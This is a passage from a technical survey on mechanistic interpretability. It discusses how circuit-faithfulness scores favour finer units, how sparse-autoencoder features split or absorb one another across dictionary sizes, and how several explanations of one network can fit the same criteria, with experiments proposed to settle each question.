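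Averaging over sizes gives equal weight to equal ranges of $k$, so half of the score comes from circuits that keep more than half of the network's connections. Circuits that keep less than 1 per cent of the connections, the only ones a person might hope to read in a large model, contribute about 1 per cent of the score. A method could therefore be much better than other methods at finding readable circuits and score almost no higher.

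### Are neurons too fine?

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* compares several kinds of unit in Llama 3.1 8B on subject-verb agreement, using the same data, mean ablation and scores for each. An MLP layer in this model has 14,336 hidden neurons, which it combines into an output of 4,096 numbers. Circuits of hidden neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of output numbers at the same faithfulness and completeness. A general advantage for finer units would not predict this, because a circuit drawn from a larger set should often need more units, even if they are a smaller share of the set.

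A likely reason is that the layer applies its nonlinear function to each hidden neuron separately, which somewhat favours storing distinct things in distinct neurons. Nothing similar favours the individual output numbers. The hidden neurons are the larger set but give the shorter list because they correspond better to what the layer does. The result therefore shows an advantage of dividing the layer into hidden neurons rather than output numbers, not an advantage of small parts in general.

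Older comparisons often used the entries of the output vector as their "neurons" and concluded that circuits must be built from SAE features to be small. *CircuitKIT* still uses the output vector by default, partly because it takes less compute, and offers hidden neurons as an option. A researcher who accepts the default may therefore get a neuron circuit that looks unnecessarily bad.

The apparent advantage of SAE features over neurons also came partly from the search method. With integrated gradients, a common way of estimating each unit's effect, SAE features still needed somewhat smaller circuits than hidden neurons. With a newer method called RelP, the gap closed, and about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness.

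A finer circuit may still fail to isolate what is distinctive about a task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* tests whether a task's circuit stays the same across its examples and differs from the circuits for other tasks. It finds a trade-off between these two properties for circuits made of attention heads and MLP blocks, individual neurons, or SAE features, which it tests only in Gemma-2-2B.

### Scores for attribution graphs

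Faithfulness scores test a circuit by ablation, whereas the usual scores for attribution graphs measure how much of the graph the features account for. These graphs also contain error nodes, which stand for whatever the dictionary fails to reconstruct. Anthropic researchers introduced two scores for these graphs in 2025. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that traces back to input words rather than error nodes. The completeness score is the share of each node's direct input that comes from features or words, averaged with more weight on influential nodes.

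Suppose the output gets 70 per cent of its input from one feature and 30 per cent from an error, and the feature gets 80 per cent of its own input from the words and 20 per cent from another error. The replacement score is $0.7 \times 0.8 = 0.56$. The output has a weight of 1 and the feature a weight of 0.7, so the completeness score is

$$\frac{1 \times 0.7 + 0.7 \times 0.8}{1 + 0.7} \approx 0.74$$

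Completeness is higher because it doesn't count the feature's unexplained input again when judging the output.

If we split the feature into two identical halves, neither score changes. If a larger dictionary halves both errors, the replacement score rises to $0.85 \times 0.9 \approx 0.77$. The scores therefore reward finer features only to the extent that they reduce the errors. A graph built from neurons or from whole layers has no error nodes, so it would get a perfect score at either level, and the scores can't help us choose between those levels.

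Both circuit scores favour finer detail when features have opposing effects, because they use the absolute size of each influence. Suppose two features contribute +5 and −4 to the output, and the error contributes +1. The features account for nine tenths of the total absolute influence when scored separately, but only half when merged into one feature that contributes +1. Merging changes neither the features' net contribution nor the error, so this is a genuine granularity bias. Researchers can avoid it by computing the scores before they merge any features.

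Including more features can also raise the completeness score without making the explanation much more useful, as happened with Birardi and Paulo's automated groups.

### Comparing circuits between models

Researchers also use circuits to ask whether two models solve a task in the same way, and the answer to this question, too, seems to depend on the level of detail. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained transformers to predict the next step of short logical proofs written in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. They compared an ordinary model with one that had 75 per cent of its weights at zero. They listed each model's ten highest-scoring items and measured overlap as the number of shared items divided by the number of distinct items across both lists.

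| What they compared | Overlap on solved problems | Overlap on near misses |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads, ties broken in a fixed order | 0.666 | 0.554 |
| Attention heads, ties broken at random | 0.028 | 0.027 |
| Groups of connections | 0.163 | 0.142 |
| Groups of connections, random baseline | 0.155 | 0.137 |

An overlap of 0.666 means that the lists share about eight heads out of ten, but this came mostly from the rule for breaking ties. Many heads had exactly the same score, and the fixed rule took them in the order the program listed them, which tended to pick the same heads in both models. When Sheng and Fu broke ties at random, the overlap almost disappeared. A separate analysis without ties gave an overlap of 0.006, about what one would expect by chance. The 0.666 overlap therefore doesn't show that the models use the same heads but connect them differently, or that the coarser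 description is more stable.

The result removes one apparent reason to trust heads more than connections. It doesn't show that the two models have different mechanisms, since the overlap between groups of connections was also close to chance and such lists may be a poor way to detect a shared mechanism. Some other conclusions held when the level of description changed. Sheng and Fu described attention either with one node for the query and key (the two vectors that determine which positions a head attends to) or with a separate node for each. The finer description barely changed the proportion of nodes in each circuit and did not change the ranking of three training conditions by circuit size.

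They recommend that researchers report how they extracted a circuit, how they broke ties, which baseline they used and at what level they compared the results. The random baseline is particularly important for repeated searches. Two extractions from the same model had an overlap of 0.78 to 0.80, but the random baseline for the sparser model was nearly as high, at 0.75 to 0.77.

### Small circuits in weight-sparse models

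All these studies choose how to divide an existing network. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) instead trained networks whose finest parts were meant to be readable. They forced most weights to zero during training, leaving about one in 1,000 nonzero in the sparsest models, so that each neuron has few connections. For each of 20 simple tasks in Python code, they searched for the smallest circuit that reached a chosen level of accuracy with everything else fixed at its average value.

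The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model of similar ability. The circuit that determines whether a string closes with a single or a double quotation mark has just 12 nodes and nine connections. In this circuit, one neuron detects a quotation mark, another records which kind it is, and an attention head carries that information to the end of the string.

The 16-fold difference is in the number of connections, and the counting method puts ordinary models at a disadvantage. Gao and colleagues removed nodes but not individual connections, then counted every nonzero weight between the remaining nodes. In an ordinary model, nearly all of those weights are nonzero, even if many don't contribute to the task. A search that also removed unnecessary connections might narrow the gap.

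Gao and colleagues also ablated the circuits, which severely harmed the models' performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient. They then used one circuit to predict mistakes. This circuit measures a list's nesting depth by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the preceding text, so a long enough list should dilute the signal. The complete model did fail on long lists, as did ordinary models of similar ability. A correct prediction about the intact network is much stronger evidence than a good score for the pruned one.

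In 2026, a researcher replicated the main result on three tasks in simple English. Sparse models usually had smaller circuits, this time counted in nodes, although the advantage was weaker on one task. But several of the circuits were misleading.

- About 30 nodes were enough to make the model produce "is" after men's names and "when" after women's, a rule it had never learned. The real task of choosing "he" or "she" took about 10.
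- One circuit had no working attention pattern and spread attention evenly over the text, whereas the same head in the full model looked mainly at the name.
- Some nodes responded to different things before and after pruning. One responded to men's names in the full model and to women's names in the circuit.
- Many searches found a circuit that worked only when the two people in a sentence were of different genders. On sentences with two people of the same gender, these circuits almost always gave the wrong answer, while the full model gave the right one a probability of 81 per cent on average.

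These results are a serious problem for judging circuits by size and accuracy alone. When nodes are this small and numerous, a search can assemble a new mechanism from the network's parts. The nonsense task shows this most clearly, because there was no existing mechanism to find.

The replication's results are weaker evidence against the circuits of Gao and colleagues, because it set ablated nodes to zero instead of to their averages. The researcher chose zero because it gave smaller circuits, but later suspected that averages would have given larger, more faithful ones. Gao and colleagues had already conceded that their own ablation was an imperfect test, and recommended stricter ones. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) has since found that many single weights in weight-sparse models have a recognisable role, unlike those in ordinary models.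 This makes a circuit easier to read, but it doesn't show whether the full model uses the circuit in the same way.

### A controlled comparison

The evidence is consistent with two explanations for why finer circuits score higher. Smaller units may separate the parts that matter from those that don't, or they may simply give the search more freedom to fit the score. An experiment that varied only the level of detail could distinguish between these explanations.

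*Induction Meets Biology* (2026), a study of how protein models detect repeated sequences, suggests a good starting point. It first found a circuit of attention heads and MLP layers with a faithfulness of about 85 per cent. It then kept only the most important neurons in those MLP layers, as few as would hold faithfulness near 80 per cent. Because the finer circuit lies inside the coarser one, the two explanations concern the same mechanism, and the loss of faithfulness from the additional pruning is known.

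A full comparison would need several further steps.

1. Choose a network and a behaviour, and find circuits at each level with the same ablation, the same kind of search and the same amount of computation.
2. Score them on new inputs, and report their size as a share of the network, a number of parts and a number of bits.
3. Repeat the search after replacing the neurons in each layer with the same number of random mixtures of them. These are just as fine, but the network has no reason to use them as units.
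4. Repeat it again for a nonsense task, to see how easily each level can produce a behaviour the model doesn't have.
5. Take pairs of circuits with equal faithfulness and ask which better predicts what the intact model does on unfamiliar inputs and after new interventions.

The random mixtures measure how much of the gain comes from having more units to choose from. The comparison in Llama 3.1 8B suggests that real neurons would easily outperform the mixtures, but that experiment didn't include whole MLP blocks or a nonsense task. Attention heads would also be a useful test, because mixing a head's value channels and undoing the mixture in the next matrix doesn't change what the network computes. Individual value channels therefore have no special status, so a circuit that depends on particular ones is somewhat suspect.

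The predictions in the last step provide the independent standard that the definition of granularity bias requires. Suppose a neuron circuit and a head circuit both score 90 per cent for faithfulness, but the head circuit correctly predicts the results of 80 per cent of the new interventions and the neuron circuit only 60 per cent. The score would then overrate the neuron circuit, and if this happened across many behaviours, it would be biased towards detail. If neuron circuits predicted better at equal faithfulness, the score would be biased against detail, and researchers who stop at heads would miss understanding that the score doesn't measure.

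## Do feature dictionaries drift toward narrower features?

In 2023, Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic trained sparse autoencoders of several sizes on the same small language model. A smaller dictionary had one feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as a string of letters and digits. A larger dictionary had three features instead: one for letters in base64, one for digits, and one for base64 that encodes ordinary text.

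Some narrowing of this kind is just arithmetic. The average feature is active on a share of tokens equal to L0, the average number of features active per token, divided by the size of the dictionary. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) describes eight dictionaries for the same layer of GPT-2 small. The smallest has 768 features and an L0 of about 35, so its average feature is active on 4.6 per cent of tokens. The largest has 98,304 features and an L0 of about 44, so its average feature is active on 0.045 per cent of tokens, roughly a hundredth as often.

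A drop in average breadth is harmless by itself, because a larger dictionary could keep every broad feature and still lower the average a lot by adding thousands of narrow ones. The drift matters if broad features disappear, especially ones the network uses. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a punctuation feature that splits into separate features for commas, full stops and question marks, although the broad category may be the one that affects the model's behaviour.

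### A feature with a hole in it

A broad feature can also remain in the dictionary but fail to activate on some of the cases it should cover. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied how Gemma-2-2B names the first letter of a word. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the letter from the model's activations, and looked for SAE features that do the same job. In a dictionary of about 16,000 features, one that seemed to mean "starts with S" was active on most such words but not on "short". A narrower feature, which responds to "short" in any capitalisation, was active instead.

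The narrower feature carried the spelling information in place of the main feature. Its direction was about a fifth as similar to the probe's as the main feature's was, but on "short" it was about five times as active as the main feature typically is. It therefore contributed about as much of the "starts with S" direction as the main feature typically does. Ablating it affected the model's spelling of "short" far more than ablating any other feature did. When Chanin and colleagues removed the "starts with S" part of its direction beforehand, the effect disappeared.

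They call this feature absorption, and it follows from how SAEs are trained. Suppose $s$ is the direction for "starts with S" and $h$ is a perpendicular direction for everything else about "short", both of length 1. A dictionary can represent the word in two ways:

$$s + h \;=\; 1 \cdot s + 1 \cdot h \;=\; \sqrt{2} \cdot \frac{s+h}{\sqrt{2}}$$

With separate features for $s$ and $h$, two features are active and their total activity is 2. With one feature for the combination, the total is 1.41. Both dictionaries reconstruct the input perfectly, but the second has a lower L0 and a lower L1 penalty. The usual scores therefore show a clear granularity bias, ranking the second dictionary higher even though anyone who trusted its label "starts with S" would be wrong about "short".

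Chanin and colleagues confirmed the cause with artificial data made from four perpendicular directions. A dictionary of four features recovered the directions perfectly when they occurred independently. But when one direction occurred only together with another, the broader feature stopped firing whenever the narrower one fired, and the narrower feature absorbed the broader one's direction. The dictionary had as many features as there were directions, so its size did not cause the problem.

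Absorption appeared in every real SAE tested, including hundreds of published ones for Gemma-2-2B, and it was more common in wider and sparser dictionaries. The measure probably understates absorption, because it counts a case only when the main features are completely inactive and one other feature clearly dominates. In dictionaries with a high L0, where more features are active at once, the first-letter features missed fewer words but also responded to more words starting with other letters.

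Plain splitting is less of a problem. One dictionary had separate features for words beginning with uppercase "L" and lowercase "l". Both were easy to find. Chanin and colleagues point out that the pair may be more useful than a single feature, depending on the question.

### Why "dog" and "labrador" can't both survive

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, shows that absorption and splitting are properties of the training objective, whatever the network is doing. He studies the standard version with an L1 penalty:

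$$\min \; \mathbb{E}\left[\, \|Wz + b - x\|^2 + 2\lambda \|z\|_1 \right], \qquad z \ge 0, \quad \|w_d\| = 1$$

Here $z$ holds the feature activations, the columns $w_d$ of $W$ are the feature directions, and $b$ is a fixed offset. Dorrell asks what the best possible $z$ and $W$ would be, ignoring how a real SAE computes $z$.

At an optimum, no small change can reduce the loss. From this he derives a condition that relates each feature to all the others. For a single pair of features $A$ and $B$ that are sometimes off together, it comes to

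$$1 - \cos\theta_{AB} \;\le\; \max_{A \text{ off}} \; \frac{z_B}{\text{mean}(z_B)}$$

where $\theta_{AB}$ is the angle between their directions. The right-hand side is the strongest activity of $B$ on any input where $A$ is off, relative to $B$'s average over all inputs.

Let $A$ be "dog" and $B$ be "labrador". All labradors are dogs, so "labrador" is never active when "dog" is off, and the right-hand side is zero. The condition then holds only if $\cos\theta_{AB} = 1$, so the two features point in the same direction and are one feature. An optimal dictionary therefore can't contain both in their natural form. It can have a separate feature for each breed, which is splitting, or a "labrador" feature and a "dog" feature that is off for labradors, which is absorption. Dorrell treats absorption as splitting with a leftover category, "any other dog".

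The "dog" feature is also impure when the dictionary has no "labrador" feature, because the optimum mixes some of the labrador direction into "dog".

An example shows how far the pressure can go. Suppose three texts mention labradors. The labrador direction has strength 1 in each text, and the perpendicular dog direction has strengths 1, 2 and 3. All the dictionaries below reconstruct the three texts perfectly.

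| Features | Total activity | Texts on which "dog" is active |
|---|---|---|
| "Dog" and "labrador" | 9.00 | 3 |
| "Dog" and an equal mixture of dog and labrador | 7.24 | 2 |
| One feature for each text | 6.81 | 0 |

The L1 penalty favours the last dictionary. This holds in general because reconstructing $x$ exactly takes a total activity of at least the length of $x - b$, and a single feature pointing from $b$ to $x$ achieves that minimum. If there are enough features, giving every data point its own feature is therefore a global optimum.

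Splitting can stop sooner, because data points on the same ray from $b$ can share a feature and those within a distance $\lambda$ of $b$ need none. When Dorrell trained a dictionary of 30 features on points arranged in a cross, it used only four, one for each arm. But a language model's activations are unlikely to lie on a few rays, so in practice the objective will nearly always reward further splitting.

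### What the GPT-2 check can detect

Dorrell tested the condition on an SAE with 24,576 features for layer 8 of GPT-2 small. He checked about 14 million ordered pairs, drawn from the roughly 3,700 features that were active on more than 0.5 per cent of tokens, and found no violations on text like the training data. He then lowered the cutoff to 0.2 per cent, which raised the totals to 8,800 features and 77 million pairs, and again found no violations.

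The condition failed for 146 pairs when he applied the same SAE to activations from layer 4, and for some pairs on computer code and on French and German Wikipedia. One feature, for example, responds to foreign words in English text. On French Wikipedia it is active almost everywhere, so ordinary grammar features are active only when it is, which almost never happens in English. The test could therefore be a way to notice, with little computation, that a dictionary no longer suits the data.

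It is much weaker as evidence about narrowing. Suppose "labrador" is active on 1 per cent of tokens, always at the same strength. A single token where "labrador" is on and "dog" is off makes the right-hand side of the condition 100, while the left-hand side cannot exceed 2. A dictionary whose "dog" feature covers every labrador except one would therefore pass. Dorrell notes that one token can be enough. He also ran a stricter test on larger sets of features together, but only for 25 target features.

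The cutoff also matters because nearly two thirds of the features were active on fewer than 0.2 per cent of tokens, and those are the narrow ones. A feature for a dog breed would almost certainly be among them. The clean result fits the theory, but we can't infer from it how many broad features this dictionary has lost.

### Stitching dictionaries together

Leask and colleagues compared dictionaries of different sizes by moving features from a larger one into a smaller one. They called a feature novel if its direction had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every feature in the smaller GPT-2 dictionary. Adding novel features usually improved the reconstruction, but adding the others usually made it worse because the dictionary then represented the same information twice. Leask and colleagues therefore replaced the smaller dictionary's counterparts with these overlapping features.

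Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 (about 43 per cent) were new relative to the 768-feature dictionary. One responds to the phrase "make sure", and the smaller dictionary has nothing like it. Some of the other features were almost exact copies of ones in the smaller dictionary. So enlarging a dictionary doesn't only split existing features.

Other features in the larger dictionaries were similar to several features in a smaller one, which suggests that they combine concepts. The paper's example of coloured shapes works like the earlier one with features A and B. Using nine features such as "blue square" gives a lower L0 than using six for separate colours and shapes, but that doesn't make the nine features natural units.

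To look for such combinations, they trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 feature directions of a large GPT-2 dictionary. It described each direction using about four of 2,304 broader "meta-features". The direction for Albert Einstein broke down into science, famous people, Germany, electricity, space, and words beginning with E. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature from five options 73 per cent of the time. The meta-features also resembled the features of an ordinary dictionary of similar size.

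Leask and colleagues conclude that small dictionaries are incomplete, that features in large ones are often not atomic, and that no single size gives the correct set of units. They recommend choosing a size to suit the task, as the purpose view would suggest. The evidence for incompleteness is strong, but the evidence that features are not atomic is weaker, because the meta-SAE explained only 55 per cent of the variance in the directions. Science, Germany and fame therefore left much of the "Einstein" direction unexplained, and the remainder could be a direction of its own. Some of the parts are also odd, such as "Californian cities" in the feature for the Android operating system. Even a perfect decomposition of the dictionary's directions wouldn't show that GPT-2 computes with the parts.

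### Broad features that persist

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, defend the idea that there is a correct set of units. They assume that a network builds each activation from a fixed list of $M$ atomic features with at most $K$ active at once, and ask what a dictionary with room for only $m$ of them would learn. Their answer, which they call the recovery principle, is that it recovers an atom $i$ if

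$$p_i \;\ge\; C \sum_{j > m} p_j$$

where $p_i$ is how often atom $i$ is active, the atoms are numbered from most to least common, and $C$ is a constant. The sum is the combined frequency of all the atoms that don't fit. It shrinks as the dictionary grows, so more atoms qualify and none of the earlier ones drop out. The principle also applies to hierarchies, with some adjustments, so a large enough dictionary should have "dog" and "labrador" side by side.

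The guarantee is weak. If the frequency of the $i$-th atom falls as $1/i^2$, the guarantee covers a number of atoms proportional to $\sqrt{m}$, and $\sqrt{4{,}096}$ is only 64. In experiments, far more features had matches. Peng and colleagues used about 90 million texts to train dictionaries with 512 to 131,072 features on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. The models were Gemini Embedding 2 and one based on Llama. Two features counted as a match if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Of the features in the 4,096-feature dictionaries, 73 per cent (Gemini) and 69 per cent (Llama) had a match in every larger dictionary.

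Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared between 26 and 59 per cent of their features. For principal component analysis, an older method of finding directions in data, the figure was at most 15 per cent and usually close to zero.

Persistence was lower for larger dictionaries, and only 48 per cent of the features in the 32,768-feature Gemini dictionary persisted. But when Peng and colleagues retrained that dictionary with a different random seed, only 54 per cent of the features matched, so most of the instability was not due to size. Common features were much more likely to persist than rare ones. The larger dictionaries had about as many broad features as the smaller ones, plus a longer tail of narrow ones, which is the harmless kind of narrowing.

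They also explain why a broad feature might vanish and come back. If a dictionary has room for only one feature about pets, the best choice is a general "pet" feature. With room for two, "pet and dog" and "pet and cat" are better, so no single feature covers all pets. With room for three, the dictionary can have "pet", "dog" and "cat". The table shows this pattern for words that begin with "a" in the Gemini dictionaries. For each two-letter beginning, it gives the share of words on which the best "a" feature was active.

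| Dictionary size | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

The dictionaries differed both in size and in how many features they could use per text, which was 32 for the two smaller ones and 128 for the largest. When Peng and colleagues allowed 128 features at several of the smaller sizes, the dip disappeared. They suggest that splitting may come mainly from too strict a limit on active features.

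The matching test is loose. An equal mixture of "dog" and "labrador" has a cosine similarity of 0.707 with "dog", so an absorbing feature could narrowly pass as a surviving "dog" feature. The "a" feature in the table shows a related problem. At size 2,048, its direction was still nearly the same as the "a" direction in the largest dictionary, although the feature missed most words beginning with "ab", "ap" and "as".

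Peng and colleagues therefore also compared when features were active, and required a correlation of at least 0.7. By this measure, 60 per cent of the features in the 4,096-feature Gemini dictionary persisted, as did 66 per cent in the Llama one. This is better evidence that broad features survive. If features are simply on or off, a narrow feature inside a rare broad one reaches a correlation of 0.7 only if it covers about half of the broad one's cases. The test would therefore detect a broad feature splitting into many small pieces, but would miss one that was no longer active in a few cases, such as "short".

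### Where the two accounts conflict

Dorrell's theory seems to imply that broad features must disappear from the dictionary, while the recovery principle seems to imply that they remain or return. Much of this disagreement comes from different assumptions.

| | Dorrell | Peng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Sparsity | Penalty on total activity | At most $k$ features active, no penalty |
| Inputs | A fixed set of data points | Atoms occur in a rich variety of combinations and strengths |
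| Tested on | Tokens inside GPT-2 small | Whole texts in two embedding models |
| Very wide dictionary | Up to one feature per data point | Broad and narrow atoms side by side |

The treatment of sparsity probably matters most. Under an L1 penalty, absorption reduces the loss however small $\lambda$ is, because it lowers total activity without harming the reconstruction. Under a fixed limit of $k$ active features, absorption only frees a place for another feature, which helps only if the input needs more than $k$. This would explain why the dip disappeared at $k = 128$, and why Chanin and colleagues' artificial dictionary, trained with a small L1 penalty, absorbed a feature even though it had room for all four. But a fixed limit alone does not prevent absorption, since Chanin and colleagues also found it in dictionaries with such a limit, trained on Llama 3.2 1B. Peng and colleagues' account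 implies that the limit there was too low.

The hierarchies that Peng and colleagues found are also looser than the one in Dorrell's argument. They extracted 114,762 pairs of broad and narrow features from the largest Gemini dictionary, including "food" and "potatoes", and "jazz" and "John Coltrane". The broad feature in each pair had to be active in at least about 70 per cent of the narrow one's cases. This threshold allows many exceptions, and a single exception can satisfy Dorrell's pairwise condition. The pairs are therefore compatible with his theory, and some of the broad features may be inactive in many cases where they should apply.

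Variation in strength could also affect absorption. In the example with three labrador texts, the equal mixture fully replaced "dog" only on the text where the dog and labrador directions were equally strong. "Dog" stayed active on the other two, though more weakly. A particular word presumably starts with S to the same degree every time, so "short" can absorb the spelling feature completely. Topics in longer texts vary much more in strength. This may be one reason absorption is more visible in spelling tests on tokens than in embeddings of whole texts, but nobody has tested it.

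The limit of one feature per data point has little relevance to the experiments. Peng and colleagues' largest Gemini dictionary had about 685 texts per feature, and a dictionary that memorised its training texts would be of little use on new ones.

Researchers still disagree about strict hierarchies in dictionaries trained with an L1 penalty. Peng and colleagues think a penalty that causes splitting is too strong, and they expect broad features to return in larger dictionaries with more features active. According to Dorrell, "dog" and "labrador" can't coexist in their natural form at any dictionary size or with any positive penalty. Leask and colleagues treat the parts of "Einstein" as evidence that large dictionaries don't find atoms. Peng and colleagues instead see them as a sign that the dictionary was allowed too few active features at once, and they expect the shared parts to separate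 out if more are allowed.

Peng and colleagues offer some evidence that larger dictionaries have narrower features. The typical cosine similarity between features for different "a" beginnings fell from 0.144 in the 32,768-feature Gemini dictionary to 0.008 in the largest, which suggests the features may no longer have shared an "a" component. But the number of active features also doubled from 64 to 128, so the change can't be attributed to dictionary size alone.

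### Dictionaries with built-in levels

Instead of waiting for broad features to return, a researcher can change the objective to protect them. Bart Bussmann and colleagues proposed Matryoshka SAEs in 2025, named after Russian nesting dolls. The features have a fixed order, and the first $m_1$ must reconstruct the activation on their own, as must the first $m_2$, and so on up to the full dictionary:

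$$\sum_{m \,\in\, \{m_1 < m_2 < \cdots\}} \|x - \hat{x}_{1:m}\|^2 \;+\; \text{sparsity term}$$

This discourages absorption. For example, suppose "dog" and "labrador" both have strength 1 in a text, and only "dog" belongs to the inner dictionary. If "dog" is active, the inner dictionary's squared error is 1, because it misses the labrador part. If the "labrador" feature absorbs "dog", the inner dictionary misses both parts and its error is 2. With Dorrell's L1 penalty, absorption would reduce the penalty on this text by about $1.17\lambda$, so it would lower the total loss only if $\lambda$ were above about 0.85. In an ordinary SAE, absorption lowers the total loss for any positive $\lambda$.

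Bussmann and colleagues found that Matryoshka SAEs had less absorption, with a small loss in reconstruction accuracy. *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for SAEs, tests for absorption by finding words that the main first-letter features miss and other features cover. It extends the measure of Chanin and colleagues to partial absorption and to cases where several features jointly cover a word. Matryoshka SAEs do slightly worse than other designs on its standard measures of reconstruction and sparsity, but much better on its tests of whether features separate concepts cleanly. Someone choosing a dictionary by the standard measures would therefore tend to reject the one that keeps its broad features.

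The absorption test covers only first letters, where it is clear which words the broad feature should include. For most concepts, this is not clear. The researcher also chooses the sizes of the nested dictionaries, which partly determines how many levels there are and how broad the top one is. Even if a network has no broad feature for some family of concepts, a small inner dictionary may learn one, because the family average is the best reconstruction possible with so few features.

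Other designs change how the dictionary selects features. Valérie Costa and colleagues use matching pursuit, which picks one feature at a time and subtracts its contribution before picking the next. A "dog" feature can then account for what all dogs share, and a "labrador" feature for part of what is left. Peng and colleagues think such designs may be less necessary if ordinary dictionaries are large enough and have a suitable limit on the number of active features.

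### An experiment to decide between them

The simplest test would add an artificial hierarchy of features to real activations. A researcher could add a "parent" direction to 5 per cent of the inputs and a "child" direction to a fifth of those, then train dictionaries on the result. The researcher would know the true features and could control whether the child ever occurs without its parent and whether their strengths vary independently, which are the details on which the accounts differ.

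The dictionaries should range from a few thousand features to a million, with several random seeds at each size. Half would use an L1 penalty at several strengths, and half would limit the number of active features to $k$, for several values of $k$. All would be trained on the same activations. Repeating this on both a language model's tokens and an embedding model's texts would show whether the kind of model matters. For each dictionary, the researcher would find the feature that best identifies the parent and record how often it is active when the child is present and how often it is active when the parent is absent.

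If Dorrell is right, a strict hierarchy with fixed strengths should leave a hole in the parent feature at every dictionary size and L1 strength, and the hole should shrink once the child sometimes occurs without the parent. If Peng and colleagues are right that the cause is too small a budget, the hole should close as the dictionary grows and more features can be active, whether sparsity comes from an L1 penalty or a fixed limit on active features. If the hole closes under the fixed limit but stays open under the penalty, each account would be right about its own objective, and researchers could avoid much of the drift by dropping the penalty.

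Planted directions play no part in the network's computation, so the last step would use natural hierarchies such as first letters. A researcher would change the "starts with S" direction and check whether the model's spelling changes in the same way for "short", "snake" and every other S-word. If the spelling does change in the same way, the network uses the broad feature, and a dictionary without that feature omits part of the mechanism. If each word needs its own intervention, the narrower features are the better description.

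## Do the criteria agree on one level?

If faithfulness, description length and the other criteria all led to the same explanation of a network, it would matter little which criterion came first. But more than one explanation may satisfy even a single criterion. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* on networks small enough that they could check a very large number of candidate explanations.

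### Every explanation of a tiny network

Méloux and colleagues' main example is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. It computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one input is on. They searched for explanations in two ways.

In the circuit-first search, the researchers ran each possible sub-network by itself and kept as circuits the 85 that always gave the right answer. They then labelled every neuron in these circuits with a logic gate, such as AND or OR, by choosing a boundary that splits its activations into 0s and 1s. A set of labels was a valid reading if the gates fitted the activations throughout the circuit. The circuits had an average of 535.8 valid readings each, for a total of 45,543.

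In the algorithm-first search, they wrote down two ways of building XOR from simpler gates and looked for neurons that could stand for the intermediate steps with an IIA of 100 per cent. Both algorithms fitted the network, and there were 159 perfect minimal mappings between them. ("Minimal" excludes any mapping contained in a larger one.)

They repeated both searches on many networks, each trained on a single logic gate.

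| | Circuit first | Algorithm first |
|---|---|---|
| Median number of explanations, 2 neurons per hidden layer | 38 | 8 |
| Median number of explanations, 5 neurons per hidden layer | 910,000 | 3,700 |
| Networks with exactly one explanation | None | Under 2% |

The circuit-first counts are underestimates, because this search skipped circuits that kept more than 70 per cent of the network.

### What the readings have in common

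These numbers overstate how many truly different explanations there are. Méloux and colleagues list all 24 readings of one circuit in another XOR network. One of its neurons is most active when neither input is on, less active when one is, and least active when both are. The neuron computes "not both" if the boundary between 0 and 1 is set low, and "neither" if it is set high. Both labels fit because the neuron effectively counts how many inputs are on, and a two-valued label has to merge two of the three counts.

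Other readings differ only in cases that never arise. If "neither" is true, "not both" must also be true, so "not both or neither" always has the same value as "not both" alone. The list still counts these as different gates. If we count gates as the same when they agree on every combination that a real input produces, the 24 readings reduce to six.

The algorithm-first results for this network shrink in a similar way. Four of 56 formulas for XOR fitted, with 12 mappings in total. They form two pairs, and the formulas in each pair differ only in whether they name a step or its negation. The second pair adds a redundant check to the first. The step "at least one input is on" fits either of two neurons, so a real ambiguity about location remains.

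Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't remove this ambiguity. All 24 readings use the same five neurons, so counting neurons can't distinguish them. Preferring the shortest formula would eliminate the redundant check but leave both locations possible. Méloux and colleagues report that sparsity couldn't single out one explanation in their experiments either, and they question whether one extra node is a good reason to reject an entirely different explanation.

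It is less clear how far the result extends beyond toy networks. The number of explanations fell as a network learned more gates at once, up to four, perhaps because it had less spare capacity. A language model learns far more than four things, so it might have fewer explanations still. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, and found 3,209 perfect circuits in its last few layers. Any of these can be joined to the intact earlier layers, so the full network has at least as many. But those last layers were only three neurons wide, so the part they searched was itself a tiny network.

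In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) looked for alternative sets of neurons in three pretrained language models with one to two billion parameters. Each question took two steps, such as going from *The Lion King* to its main character, Simba, and then from Simba to Scar. Copying the activations of 12 selected neurons from the first-step question into the two-step question made the model prefer the first-step answer ("Simba") to the final answer ("Scar") for 28 of 32 questions. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets that shared no neurons were each enough to change the preference.

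This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model only modestly preferred the right answer, but in only four of the 13 where its preference was stronger. Yavuz chose the dividing line after seeing some of the results. So pretrained models do have interchangeable groups of neurons, at least for this purpose. But several ways of pushing a model towards a wrong answer are weaker evidence than several explanations of how it finds the right one.

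### Rivals and levels

Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible if they have the same goal and simplify the network in the same way, but describe different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. They accept that explanations at different levels of abstraction can coexist. Their result therefore shows that the criteria can fail to identify a single explanation within a level, which is a different problem from choosing between levels.

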